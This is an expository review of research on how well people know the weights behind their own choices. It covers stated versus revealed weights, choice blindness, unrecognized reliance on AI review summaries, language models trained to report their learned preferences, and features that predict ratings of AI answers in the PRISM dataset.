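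Each technical remedy suits a different cause. Giving more weight to recent choices makes sense if people have learned something, but would make matters worse if they have only become tired. Methods that treat contradictions as noise suit lapses of attention, but could discard a real change of mind. The researchers therefore call for data on people's reasons, and for systems that let users comment on the AI's objectives.

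So far there is little evidence that people's stated reasons improve predictions of their choices. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked participants to compare the overall results of heart allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery, rather than choose between patients. Each participant made about 40 comparisons and could explain their answers in writing. The researchers gave the answers and explanations to language models, but none predicted people's choices more accurately than linear weights learned from the comparisons.

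This is a useful warning against expecting too much from written explanations, but Keswani and colleagues want reasons for a different purpose. If a participant writes that she had stopped reading the whole table by the fourth session, her comment may not help a model predict her next answer, but a developer who reads it would know not to treat her later choices as her considered view. The kidney survey couldn't collect much of this information because none of its four closing questions asked whether people had changed how they decided, or why.

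## How accurate people's accounts are

By the early 1970s, psychologists thought people were poor at knowing how much weight they gave each attribute when making a judgment. Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing* (1971) reviewed several hundred studies of how people use information in judgments. The lasting finding was that people overstate their reliance on minor attributes and understate their reliance on a few major ones. For example, a person might divide 100 points among ten attributes to show how much each one mattered, when two or three of them are enough to predict most of that person's judgments.

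Some of this pattern may come from arithmetic. Regression offers several ways to express an attribute's importance, and John and Edwards list the squared weight among them. Squaring widens the gap between large and small weights. Suppose a judge gives three unrelated attributes weights of 60, 30 and 10, and reports exactly that:

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights, which the judge reports correctly | 60 | 30 | 10 |
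| Squared weights, as shares of 100 | 78 | 20 | 2 |

The judge's account is perfect, but he seems to understate the major attribute by 18 points and to overstate the other two by 10 and 8. Any measure based on the share of variance an attribute explains makes an accurate account look wrong in this way. When attributes are correlated, the various measures can contradict one another completely. In 1978, John and Edwards considered it an open question which measure, if any, was psychologically valid.

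The way researchers ask for weights also affects how evenly people spread them. John and Edwards describe an experiment by Fischer and Peterson that compared two formats. In one, people gave the most important attribute a score of 100 and scored the others against it. In the other, they estimated how many times more important that attribute was than each of the others. The second format produced less even weights. So a person can seem to overstate minor attributes in one format but not in another.

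### Agreement that is hard to measure

John and Edwards rejected the discouraging view because many newer studies had found close agreement between stated and statistical weights. But most studies measured agreement by correlating weights across a handful of attributes, which can mislead in either direction. Someone with weights of 26, 25, 25 and 24 who reports 24, 25, 25 and 26 is almost exactly right, yet the correlation is −1. In John and Edwards's example of the opposite error, weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, although the second attribute has almost no weight in the first pair and almost half the weight in the second.

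In three experiments reported in *A Comparison of Different Methods for the Elicitation of Attribute Weights*, Harte and Koele (1995) asked participants to judge many profiles of fictitious people. They estimated the weight each participant gave to each attribute in three ways: from a statistical model, from what the participant said while judging, and from direct questions about importance. They considered correlations among the three sets of weights too unstable to rely on, and likely to understate agreement when the weights were nearly equal, so they preferred to test how well each set predicted the participant's judgments. All three did about equally well, and they concluded that the methods yield similar results.

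That conclusion is too encouraging, because even badly wrong weights can predict judgments well. John and Edwards work through a case with four uncorrelated attributes whose true weights are 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18. Weighting all four equally still produces scores that correlate at 0.94 with the correct ones. A person's stated weights could therefore predict his judgments well even if he had no idea which attribute mattered most to him. Wrong weights make predictions less accurate when options that are better on one attribute tend to be worse on another.

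The older research therefore supports neither the claim that people are unaware of their own weights nor the claim that they know them well. Cash and Oppenheimer put the typical correlation between weights measured in different ways at 0.40 to 0.70. Many of the studies behind that range tested whether different methods agree, without having people report on choices they had just made.

### Choosing a school

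Cash and Oppenheimer did ask for such reports. Participants imagined that they were parents and made 14 choices among three high schools, described by seven attributes such as graduation rate, average test scores and other parents' ratings. Then they rated the importance of each attribute from 1 to 9, and said what percentage of their decisions had depended on it. The correlations below are across people, averaged over the attributes:

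| Study | People | Percentages and choices | Ratings and choices | Simulated perfect knowledge | Choices decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General online sample | 191 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 18% |
| Parents of teenagers | 202 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 16% |
| Four non-academic attributes added, four academic ones removed | 214 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 18% |
| Five groups, four of which also saw an overall grade | 998 | 0.45–0.50 | 0.34–0.39 | 0.69–0.75 | 18–21% |

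The abstract's range of correlations, 0.34 to 0.54, combines the two formats. The simulation used only percentages, so its correlations of 0.69–0.79 for simulated people with perfect knowledge should be compared with the 0.45–0.54 for real people who answered in percentages.

Participants partly knew how much weight they had placed on the attributes, so Cash and Oppenheimer's conclusion that they did not know is too strong. Participants' correlations reached roughly 60 to 70% of the ceiling, and their stated weights led to the same choice as their revealed weights about four times in five, compared with one in three for random weights. Some of the remaining disagreement is measurement error, since in Cash and Oppenheimer's other domains the two sets of weights would lead to different choices 6 to 7% of the time even with perfect knowledge. Participants still fell clearly short of perfect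 knowledge, as their correlations in the third study were significantly below the simulated ones on all seven attributes.

The correlations behind these averages differ widely between attributes, from 0.15 to 0.77 in the study with non-academic attributes. A low correlation may mean that people misjudged how much weight they gave the attribute, or only that they all gave it about the same weight.

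Parents whose oldest child was of high-school age had presumably thought about schools a good deal, but their accounts were no more accurate than those of the general sample. Seeing an overall grade didn't make people's accounts accurate either. In the last study, four of the groups were also shown a grade from A+ to F, supposedly from a new website called The Cash Report. Participants treated the grade as one more attribute, although the researchers had thought that people might simply follow it and know that they had done so. The grade's average revealed weight was 12 to 17%, depending on the group, but participants put it at only 6 to 12%.

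An equal share among eight attributes would be 12.5%, so participants understated an attribute of about average importance. Based on the classic finding, one would expect them to overstate any attribute that wasn't major. The estimation method may be partly responsible, because it gives some weight even to attributes that a person ignored. The same people can therefore appear to overstate minor attributes when importance is measured by squared weights, and to understate them when it is measured by part-worth ranges.

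### Repeating the test and changing the subject

To check the reliability of their general method, the Knowledge of Weights paradigm, Cash and Oppenheimer had 239 people choose among homes in two sessions. The average correlation between stated and revealed weights was 0.54 in the first session and 0.53 in the second, so the group result was stable and practice didn't improve it. Individual scores were less stable. The distance between each person's stated and revealed weights in the first session correlated at 0.59 with the same measure in the second, which is too low to say with much confidence that one person has better self-knowledge than another.

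Participants believed their weights had hardly changed between sessions, giving an average rating of 2.0 on a scale from 1 ("stayed exactly the same") to 5 ("changed drastically"). Their stated weights were fairly steady, but their revealed weights were much less so. People may have steady priorities that they apply unevenly from one day to the next. Or they may have a fixed account of themselves that they repeat regardless of what they choose. A retest can't distinguish these explanations, because both produce accounts that are steadier than the choices.

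In a second study, Cash and Oppenheimer assigned 825 people to choose among jobs, homes, romantic partners or colleges. The correlations were about 0.5 in all four domains, but only the one for homes was significantly below the level simulated for perfect knowledge. The other two measures, the distance between weights and the share of choices decided differently, are more sensitive than the correlation, and both showed a significant shortfall from perfect knowledge in every domain.

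Participants were also confident. They rated their confidence in their stated weights at about 80 on average, with no significant differences between domains.

### Whether self-knowledge leads to better choices

The gap between stated and revealed weights would matter in practice if people who know their weights also choose things they like better. Cash and Oppenheimer tested this with music. Their 220 participants made 14 choices among imaginary pop songs described by attributes such as tempo, length and decade, then a fifteenth among three songs that, unknown to them, were real. They then listened to all three and rated their enjoyment from 0 to 100.

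Only 40% of participants gave their highest rating to the song they had picked from its description, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Those who picked well gave slightly more accurate accounts than the others, but the difference was not significant. Participants who picked a song they liked less than another lost an average of 27 points of enjoyment, and those with less accurate accounts tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.22. When the researchers included everyone, counting a good pick as a loss of zero, the correlation was 0.19 and still significant.

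The effect is small. A distance one standard deviation above average went with a loss about 4 points larger. The researchers had not planned to look only at people who picked badly, and they call the evidence suggestive. Carelessness could also explain the result. Someone who clicks through the survey carelessly will give an inaccurate account and pick a song without much thought, so the same pattern would appear even if self-knowledge did nothing to improve choices.

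### A hundred choices about homes and films

Morris and colleagues judged people's accounts far more favourably. They ran three studies, each with a sample of 300 Americans that matched the population in age, race and gender. Each person made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes. In the first two studies, people chose between imaginary homes to rent. Everyone got the same questions in the first study, while each person got new ones in the second. In the third, people chose between real films, described by ratings of their plot, dialogue, cinematography and other attributes. They later had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen, so these choices had a small consequence.

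| | Homes, same questions | Homes, new questions | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average within-person correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Using only each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average error per weight, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Named the whole decision rule correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

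People who combined several attributes also reported their weights well. About half of the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, and most of them could name it, which is enough for a correlation near 1, but the average correlations fell by only about 0.05 without these participants. Participants also knew more than which attributes they had ignored. When the researchers left out every attribute that a participant reported giving almost no weight, the correlations were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51.

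The drop in accuracy from homes to films is much larger than any of these corrections. The films were real, so a film with a good plot probably tended to have good dialogue too. This overlap would make it harder for the model to separate the weights, and perhaps for participants too. Whatever the reason, the results for homes should not be taken as typical of all choices.

People varied widely around these averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tried to predict who would be accurate from measures that included questionnaires about self-reflection, tests of attention and reasoning, and experience with the kind of choice. None of these predicted accuracy after correction for the number of statistical tests. They could easily have missed a weak relationship, because a correlation over nine attributes is a noisy score for one person. Still, people who felt that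 they understood themselves did not give noticeably better accounts, which is a reason not to treat the high confidence of Cash and Oppenheimer's participants as strong evidence of accuracy.

### Knowing the weights but not the rule

Participants were less successful at describing how they had turned the weights into choices. Each participant's answers about the three heuristics corresponded to one of the six decision rules, and for 35 to 47% of participants that rule fitted their choices best. Random guessing would identify the best-fitting rule about 17% of the time.

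Averaged over the three studies, participants named their own rule correctly about 39% of the time. Beating random guessing is not very impressive, because some rules are more common than others. Weighted adding best described 40% of participants across the studies, so an analyst who guessed it for everyone, without seeing their choices, would be right about 40% of the time.

The reports were still somewhat informative, since participants who had used a particular heuristic were about twice as likely to report it as participants who hadn't. The model can also be wrong, and it misidentified the heuristics in 10 to 20% of cases even with simulated participants. But a researcher who wants to know whether somebody added up weights or counted advantages shouldn't rely on that person's answer alone.

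### What the experts predicted

Morris and colleagues tested whether these results would surprise specialists by describing the home studies to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of them and asking for forecasts. The experts predicted an average within-person correlation of 0.44, about half of what the researchers had found. The highest forecast was 0.80, which only three experts gave. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts were much more accurate about decision rules. They predicted that 36% of participants would report all the heuristics correctly, and the actual figures were 35% and 36%.

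The experts' forecasts were too low even for the participants who used several attributes, whose correlations averaged 0.75 and 0.82. The experts may not have foreseen that half of the participants would decide by one attribute, which makes a high correlation easy to achieve, but that explains at most part of their error. Judging by these data, the profession underestimated people's self-knowledge. To find out how much of the 0.80 reflects knowledge of oneself in particular, the researchers compared participants with outsiders who had seen the same choices. The outsiders were less accurate.

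### Why the two verdicts differ

The subject matter doesn't explain the disagreement, because both programmes studied homes. They differed in at least six other respects:

| | 14-choice studies | 100-choice studies | Does it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Across people | Within each person, counting direction | Plausible, but conjecture |
| Choices | 14, each among three options | 100, each between two | Simulations show the effect of noise; the effect on behaviour is conjecture |
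| Decision rule | Everyone adds weighted attributes | Six possible rules | Partly tested |
| People who used one attribute | Apparently few | About half for homes, 15% for films | Tested; small effect |
| Instructions | Asked to recall their weights afterwards | Also told at the start to notice how they were choosing | Conjecture |
| People excluded | Few, mostly for failing basic checks | 16–22% | Conjecture |

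The kind of correlation probably matters most. Within-person correlations measure whether a renter knows that size matters more to her than the kitchen does, while across-person correlations measure whether she knows if size matters more to her than to other renters. In the German study of implicit associations, the same predictions looked far more accurate within people than across them, so a large gap can arise without any difference in what people know. To find out how much of this disagreement the kind of correlation explains, someone would have to calculate both correlations from the same choices. Both groups have published their data, so this would not require a new experiment.

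Revealed weights estimated from fourteen choices are imprecise, which lowers any correlation with them. In Cash and Oppenheimer's simulations, this imprecision accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the observed correlations and 1 for jobs, homes, partners and colleges. For schools it accounts for only about half, so imprecision alone can't reconcile the school results with the favourable verdict on people's accounts.

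A long survey might also change how people choose. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that making more than 100 choices tires people and leads them to decide by one attribute, which is easy to report. The home studies fit this argument, but the film study was just as long and only 15% of its participants relied on one attribute, so length can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could test the effect of length directly by randomly assigning people to make 14 or 100 choices about the same homes.

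Morris and colleagues think that older studies underestimated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. The same objection applies to the 14-choice studies. Cash and Oppenheimer acknowledge that their method handles one-attribute choosers poorly. The largest revealed weight it gave anyone in the three studies of their later paper was 70%, so a participant who decided entirely by commute time, and correctly reported 100%, would appear wrong by at least 30 points. But only 8% of participants reported a weight above 70% for any attribute, so such cases can't have lowered the averages much. Cash and Oppenheimer also point out that the revealed weights predicted over 90% of choices. This is less reassuring, because weights can fit choices made with many heuristics, and the weights were estimated from those same choices.

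The effect of the instructions is unknown. Telling people to notice how they are choosing may make them more observant or push them towards a simpler rule. Either would make their accounts more accurate, but only the first would mean that they were better able to observe how they ordinarily decide. To study this, Cash and Oppenheimer propose warning participants that they will have to report their weights, and Morris and colleagues propose guiding people's attention to their own thinking while they choose.

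Morris and colleagues excluded people who misunderstood the questions about heuristics, gave incoherent answers about which direction they preferred, or admitted to paying attention less than half the time. These rules are sensible, since careless answers are weak evidence about self-knowledge, but they also remove people whose accounts would probably have been poor. Cash and Oppenheimer applied no comparable rules in their school studies.

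The conclusions also differ because the researchers used different benchmarks. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people's self-knowledge with perfect knowledge and found it well below that standard, while Morris and colleagues compared it with chance and with experts' low expectations and found it well above both. These findings are compatible. The evidence most likely means that people usually know which attributes mattered most to them, know less about how their weights differ from other people's, and often can't say which rule they followed.

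### Choices that don't come in tables

Both programmes presented every option as a table of attributes, which may make accurate accounts easier to give. The table names each possible influence and gives it a value, and the questionnaire at the end lists the same names. When someone rents a real flat, the light in the living room or the landlord's manner may influence them without their putting it into words. Cash and Oppenheimer left out pictures of the homes because a picture carries information about several attributes at once. Leaving them out made the weights easier to estimate but also removed the kind of influence people might find hardest to report.

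Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes that are less explicit, and that the weights people use in such a survey may not be the ones they would use when looking for somewhere to live. Cash and Oppenheimer expect accounts of real school choices to be no more accurate than the ones they collected, because parents face dozens of schools and far more information. They acknowledge that these parents would be more motivated and might learn from experience. Neither group has tested its predictions.

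These results apply fairly directly to the kidney survey, which used the same kind of table, with eight named attributes and a value for each. However, people may find it harder to be candid about patients than about kitchens. The results are a less certain guide to choices between two answers from an AI system, because raters don't get a list of the attributes on which the answers differ.

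## Whether accurate accounts come from introspection

A renter who correctly says that size mattered most to her could have reached that answer in three ways. She may have noticed it while she was choosing. She may have looked back over her choices and seen that the larger home usually won. Or she may know that most people want space and assume that she is no different. Only the first is introspection, meaning direct awareness of how one is deciding. If she relies on what most people want, her answer will be wrong when something unexpected influences her choices.

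### Plausible theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their own behaviour using general assumptions about what causes it. When someone asks us why we chose something, we judge what could plausibly have caused such a choice and name that, rather than consulting a memory of the process. Our answer will be right if the real influence was noticeable and plausible, and if there was no other plausible influence we could name instead.

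In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the theory more directly. They had women read a job application to a crisis centre and varied five facts about it, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each judgment. Outsiders who hadn't read the application guessed how such facts would influence them. The researchers then correlated the average answers:

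| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where most people agree on what should count. The outsiders were just as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess from a general description.

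That standard is useful, but the experiments support the broader theory less well. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages. Each participant also read only one version of the application, so the effect of the coffee is a difference between two groups. A woman who said that the coffee hadn't bothered her could be right about herself even if the coffee lowered her group's average.

Adair and Spinner (1981) argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. They also considered the comparison with outsiders confounded. Participants and outsiders may agree because both are guessing, or because the participants know what influenced them and the outsiders have guessed correctly.

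A more recent objection concerns what participants should have been able to report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have looked from left to right and held off choosing until late in the row. If so, a shopper could accurately describe comparing the stockings and finding the last pair best, without knowing that the order had affected the comparison.

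Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their results therefore show that people can be badly wrong about what influenced them, but not how often this happens in ordinary choices.

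They also knew of the research on stated and revealed weights, and called it a "lonely outcropping of accuracy". They argued that the clinicians and stockbrokers in those studies had learned formal rules about what should count, and could have stated their weights before seeing any cases. To test this, they proposed asking people for their weights in advance, or for the weights a colleague would use. If those answers predicted the revealed weights as well as people's later accounts did, the accounts would not show that people had any special awareness of their own judgments.

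### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody was continuing this line of research and offered their own experimental method, which they called choice blindness. In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Participants then explained each choice with the picture in front of them. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected.

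Participants missed the great majority of these swaps and explained why they had preferred the face they were now holding. Some mentioned details that only this face had, such as earrings. The researchers found very few differences between explanations of real choices and swapped ones, which suggests that people may construct both in much the same way.

Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, describe similar results with other kinds of choice. Supermarket customers noticed no more than a third of swaps between two jams or two teas. Before the 2010 Swedish election, people filled in a questionnaire on 12 campaign issues and then had to defend their answers, some of which the experimenter had secretly reversed. They noticed only 20% of the reversals.

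These experiments show that a fluent explanation of a choice is poor evidence that the person remembers making it. They show much less about whether people know their weights. For example, the participant described earlier had weights that gave him a 55% chance of choosing a patient with two dependents and ten years to gain over one with no dependents and 20 years to gain. If he chose the first patient and an experimenter then told him that he had picked the second, he might say that he did it for the extra ten years of life. That would not explain his actual choice, but he does value years of life, and his weights made the second patient almost as attractive as the first.

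A stated weight summarises many choices, so a few such mistakes needn't make it wrong. Some evidence suggests that preferences can survive an unnoticed swap. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, analysed what participants said when they failed to notice that their pension or investment choice had changed. In 62% of these responses they kept to their initial preferences, and in 20% they implied a significant change. To test knowledge of weights directly, researchers would have to alter the weights that people had stated, or a summary of all their choices, and see whether people noticed.

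Choice blindness also makes a match between accounts and choices harder to interpret. When Johansson and colleagues had participants choose between the same faces again, participants picked the face they had originally chosen in 93% of ordinary pairs but only 56% of pairs where the experimenter had swapped the faces. What people believed about their earlier choice, and perhaps the reasons they gave for it, influenced the next one. If a survey repeatedly asks for explanations between choices, participants may start to choose in line with what they have said. Their accounts would then be accurate partly because the accounts had changed the choices. Asking for an account only at the end avoids most of this risk, although participants can still form a theory about themselves halfway through and begin to follow it.

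### What an outsider can work out

Morris and colleagues also used outsiders, but gave them much more information than Nisbett and Bellows had. They recruited 300 observers for the homes and 300 for the films, and kept 212 and 209 after the usual exclusions. Each observer saw all the choices of one original participant, the "decider", and answered the same questions about that person's weights and decision rule. The researchers paid the observers, but not the deciders, a bonus for accuracy, because people might otherwise attend less closely to a stranger's choices than to their own.

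| | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Deciders' average within-person correlation | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Observers' average correlation for the same choices | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Difference | 0.17 | 0.25 |

(The observers' figures follow from the reported differences.)

Observers did well with homes, so people could describe their own weights fairly accurately just by watching themselves choose. But deciders clearly knew more than observers. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in revealed weights for homes, and five times as much for films. Deciders were also 24 to 35% more likely to name the whole decision rule correctly, though the statistical evidence for this advantage is weaker.

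Still, the comparison measures only how much deciders know beyond what an ordinary observer can infer. The revealed weights come from the same choices that the observers saw, so a perfect analyst could have matched them exactly. Deciders may have been better than observers at inferring the weights from the choices, perhaps because they were more involved in them. They also knew which choices had felt easy, while observers saw only which home or film was chosen.

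Morris and colleagues discuss two other explanations. Deciders might have remembered choosing real homes or films in the past, or they might have had theories about themselves that a stranger wouldn't share, such as "I'm someone who would hate a small home". The researchers give three reasons to doubt that these explain the whole difference:

- People with more experience of choosing homes or films did not give more accurate accounts.
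- The tables were unlike the choices people had made before, so memories of those choices would have been of limited use.
- Observers who resembled their decider demographically were no more accurate, although they should have shared more of the decider's assumptions.

The third reason is the weakest. Two women of the same age and income can see themselves very differently, and one can know that she hates small homes while the other has no reason to suspect it. The result for experience is more relevant, but the noise in individual accuracy scores could hide a modest relationship.

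Asking people for their weights before they choose, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested, would better separate these explanations. If those answers were as accurate as the ones given afterwards, people would need only to know their preferences in advance to give accurate accounts. Asking first might change how people choose, so a comparison group would have to state their weights only afterwards. Morris and colleagues propose using subtle visual cues to change how people choose in ways those people would be unlikely to predict, then testing whether they can report the change. Memories and general theories would not help participants much in this test.

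The disagreement with Nisbett and Wilson is smaller than it looks. They accepted that people know their own past reactions, their intentions and what they were paying attention to, and that this knowledge can sometimes make them more accurate than an observer. They called this access to mental "content", not to the mental process. But a renter who knows that she kept looking at the size of each home knows something very close to how much weight she gave it. Nisbett and Wilson also said that their studies didn't cover people told to pay careful attention to their thinking. Morris and colleagues told their participants to notice how they were choosing, so both sets of results could be correct.

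### Picking out one's own policy

People might know their weights but be unable to put numbers on them. Rakow describes the usual comparison as two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and one by questioning, and the questioning can fail even when the person knows their policy well. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) instead tested whether people could recognize their own policies. Researchers using this method estimate each person's policy from their judgments, put it among other people's policies, and ask the person to pick it out.

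Recognition doesn't require people to use coarse scales or divide up 100 points. It also includes a baseline, since general knowledge of what people care about won't help someone tell their own policy from those of others who care about the same things. But the difficulty depends on which other policies are in the set. If a renter's weights are 60, 30 and 10 and the others' are 55, 35 and 10 or 50, 40 and 10, she could know exactly which attributes mattered most to her and still pick the wrong policy. The task would be much easier if the others cared mainly about the kitchen. Recognition therefore tests whether people know how they differ from others, as the across-person correlation does.

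*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* used this method with 32 British family doctors. The doctors looked for their own prescribing policies in sets that also contained their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had estimated from their decisions. The two versions may have been equally good descriptions of each doctor, or equally hard to tell from those of colleagues who had learned the same rules. Either could explain why the doctors didn't recognise their own descriptions more easily, even if those descriptions reflected something they could observe directly. The comparison also can't show whether the doctors were describing their thinking or their training, which was Nisbett and Wilson's point about experts.

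### Influences that nobody asks about

An accurate account of eight listed attributes may leave out an influence that isn't on the list, whether or not the account comes from introspection. Position, for example, influenced the shoppers in the stocking experiment. It can also matter in online shopping, where an AI-written summary of customer reviews often appears above the reviews.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four products that a friend supposedly wanted them to buy: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read the product description, then an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the summary or the reviews first, and varied whether each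 source was positive or negative. They measured a source's influence by how far the ratings moved in its direction right after people read it.

In the researchers' model, a summary shifted people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points if it came before the reviews but only 0.4 if it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

Participants also ranked the description, summary and reviews by how helpful they had been. The researchers compared the rankings of the summary and the reviews with their measured influence:

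| | Likelihood of buying | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking matched the more influential source | 67.4% | 66.2% |
| Reviews ranked higher, but the summary had more influence | 27.8% | 28.3% |
| Summary ranked higher, but the reviews had more influence | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The errors are clearly lopsided. People were influenced by AI summaries that they said had helped them less, which Wang and colleagues call "unrecognized reliance." They hadn't planned this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

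Two-thirds is also lower than the accuracy participants would have achieved by always ranking the reviews higher. Wang and colleagues report that the summary had more influence in about 27 to 28% of cases, so that strategy would have been right about 72% of the time. (The 27 to 28% figure is hard to reconcile with the table, since it would mean that participants under-credited the summary nearly every time it had more influence. Ties may explain this, because many ratings didn't change at all.) Participants still had some idea of what had influenced them, since the sources they ranked higher tended to have influenced them more, with correlations of about 0.22 to 0.25.

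But a participant who ranks the reviews higher isn't necessarily mistaken, because the question was about helpfulness, and a summary can influence people without helping them. The measure of influence also favours whichever source comes first. Suppose both sources are positive, and a participant's rating rises from 3 to 4 after the summary and stays there after the reviews. The measure attributes the whole increase to the summary, although the reviews might have had the same effect if she had seen them first. SHAP values avoid this problem by averaging over every possible order, but each participant saw the sources for a product in only one order.

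The researchers didn't ask people whether placement had affected them, so the study can't show whether they knew. But it shows that a list of sources can leave out something that changes how much influence each source has. In the kidney survey, Keswani and colleagues swapped the patients' sides when they repeated a comparison, so that position wouldn't consistently favour one patient. A participant who tended to pick the patient on the left in close cases would then seem to change his mind. The eight attributes he had to score also left out position, so he couldn't report the real reason even if he knew it.

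### Language models with assigned weights

Researchers can't directly observe a person's true weights, but they can train a language model to choose according to weights they have set. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in ceiling height, size and three other attributes. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute, and trained the models on 50 of each decision-maker's choices without showing them the weights.

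The models then made new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. The estimated weights correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They compared the answers with the estimated weights because the models had learned the assigned weights imperfectly.

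Next, they trained the models to report weights accurately, using the assigned weights of half the characters as correct answers, and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences they had never trained, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of what such a character would want:

| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
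|---|---|---|
| Assigned preferences, before training to report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Assigned preferences, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the assigned preferences, this design rules out two explanations that are hard to exclude with people. The models couldn't have guessed from common sense that Macbeth likes low ceilings, because the weights were random. The original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, gave reports that correlated with the estimated weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The models also couldn't look back at their choices, because they had made those choices in separate conversations.

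That still doesn't establish introspection. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test for it, and they point out that training a model to favour low ceilings may also have trained it to say that it favours them. The model could then give an accurate report without examining how it chooses. People might similarly learn to like large homes and to describe themselves as liking them at the same time.

The experiment can't show which of these happens in people, because a language model may arrive at its reports in a completely different way. Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for homes, but the human figure is an average of within-person correlations, while the models' figures pool the weights of many characters. The models also improved after seeing correct answers, which people in choice experiments don't get. Cash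 and Oppenheimer's participants didn't become more accurate in a second session, but nobody had shown them their revealed weights after the first. A closer equivalent in humans would be to show people their revealed weights after several sets of choices, then test whether they reported their weights more accurately for a new kind of choice.

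## General priorities and specific features in ratings of AI answers

People who rate AI answers see only text, without a table of attributes like those for the homes and the kidney patients. Someone who wants factual answers has to infer whether an answer is factual from signs such as names, dates and the amount of detail. Longer answers have more room for these, so she may tend to rate them higher.

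An analyst who fits a model to her ratings will then find a large revealed weight on length, which she never mentioned. She may still be right about herself, because she reported a quality she perceived, while the analyst measured a feature of the text (an attribute that a computer can measure directly) that may have led her to perceive it. But she could also be mistaken, if she likes long answers and believes that she likes factual ones. Researchers need to measure both the features and the perceptions to tell these cases apart.

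### What people rewarded

Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu used the public PRISM dataset in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced the dataset in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants from around the world first used sliders to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". They then held about six conversations each, some about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the participant's opening message. The participant rated each answer from "terrible" to "perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100.

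Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. They compared only answers to the same message and allowed for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. For each of seven attributes in the survey they designed a text feature to match, and they added five features that the survey didn't cover. The last column shows how much the rating changed when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature:

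| Attribute in the survey | Text feature | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity in meaning to the user's message | 3.69 |
| Well-written and coherent | Absence of cut-off endings, repetition and invented dialogue | 1.58 |
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the user's self-description | 0.83 |
| Several viewpoints | Phrases such as "critics" or "on the other hand" | 0.65 |
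| Safe | Cautions such as "seek professional help" | 0.05 |
| Creative and inspiring | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| None | Length | 5.56 |
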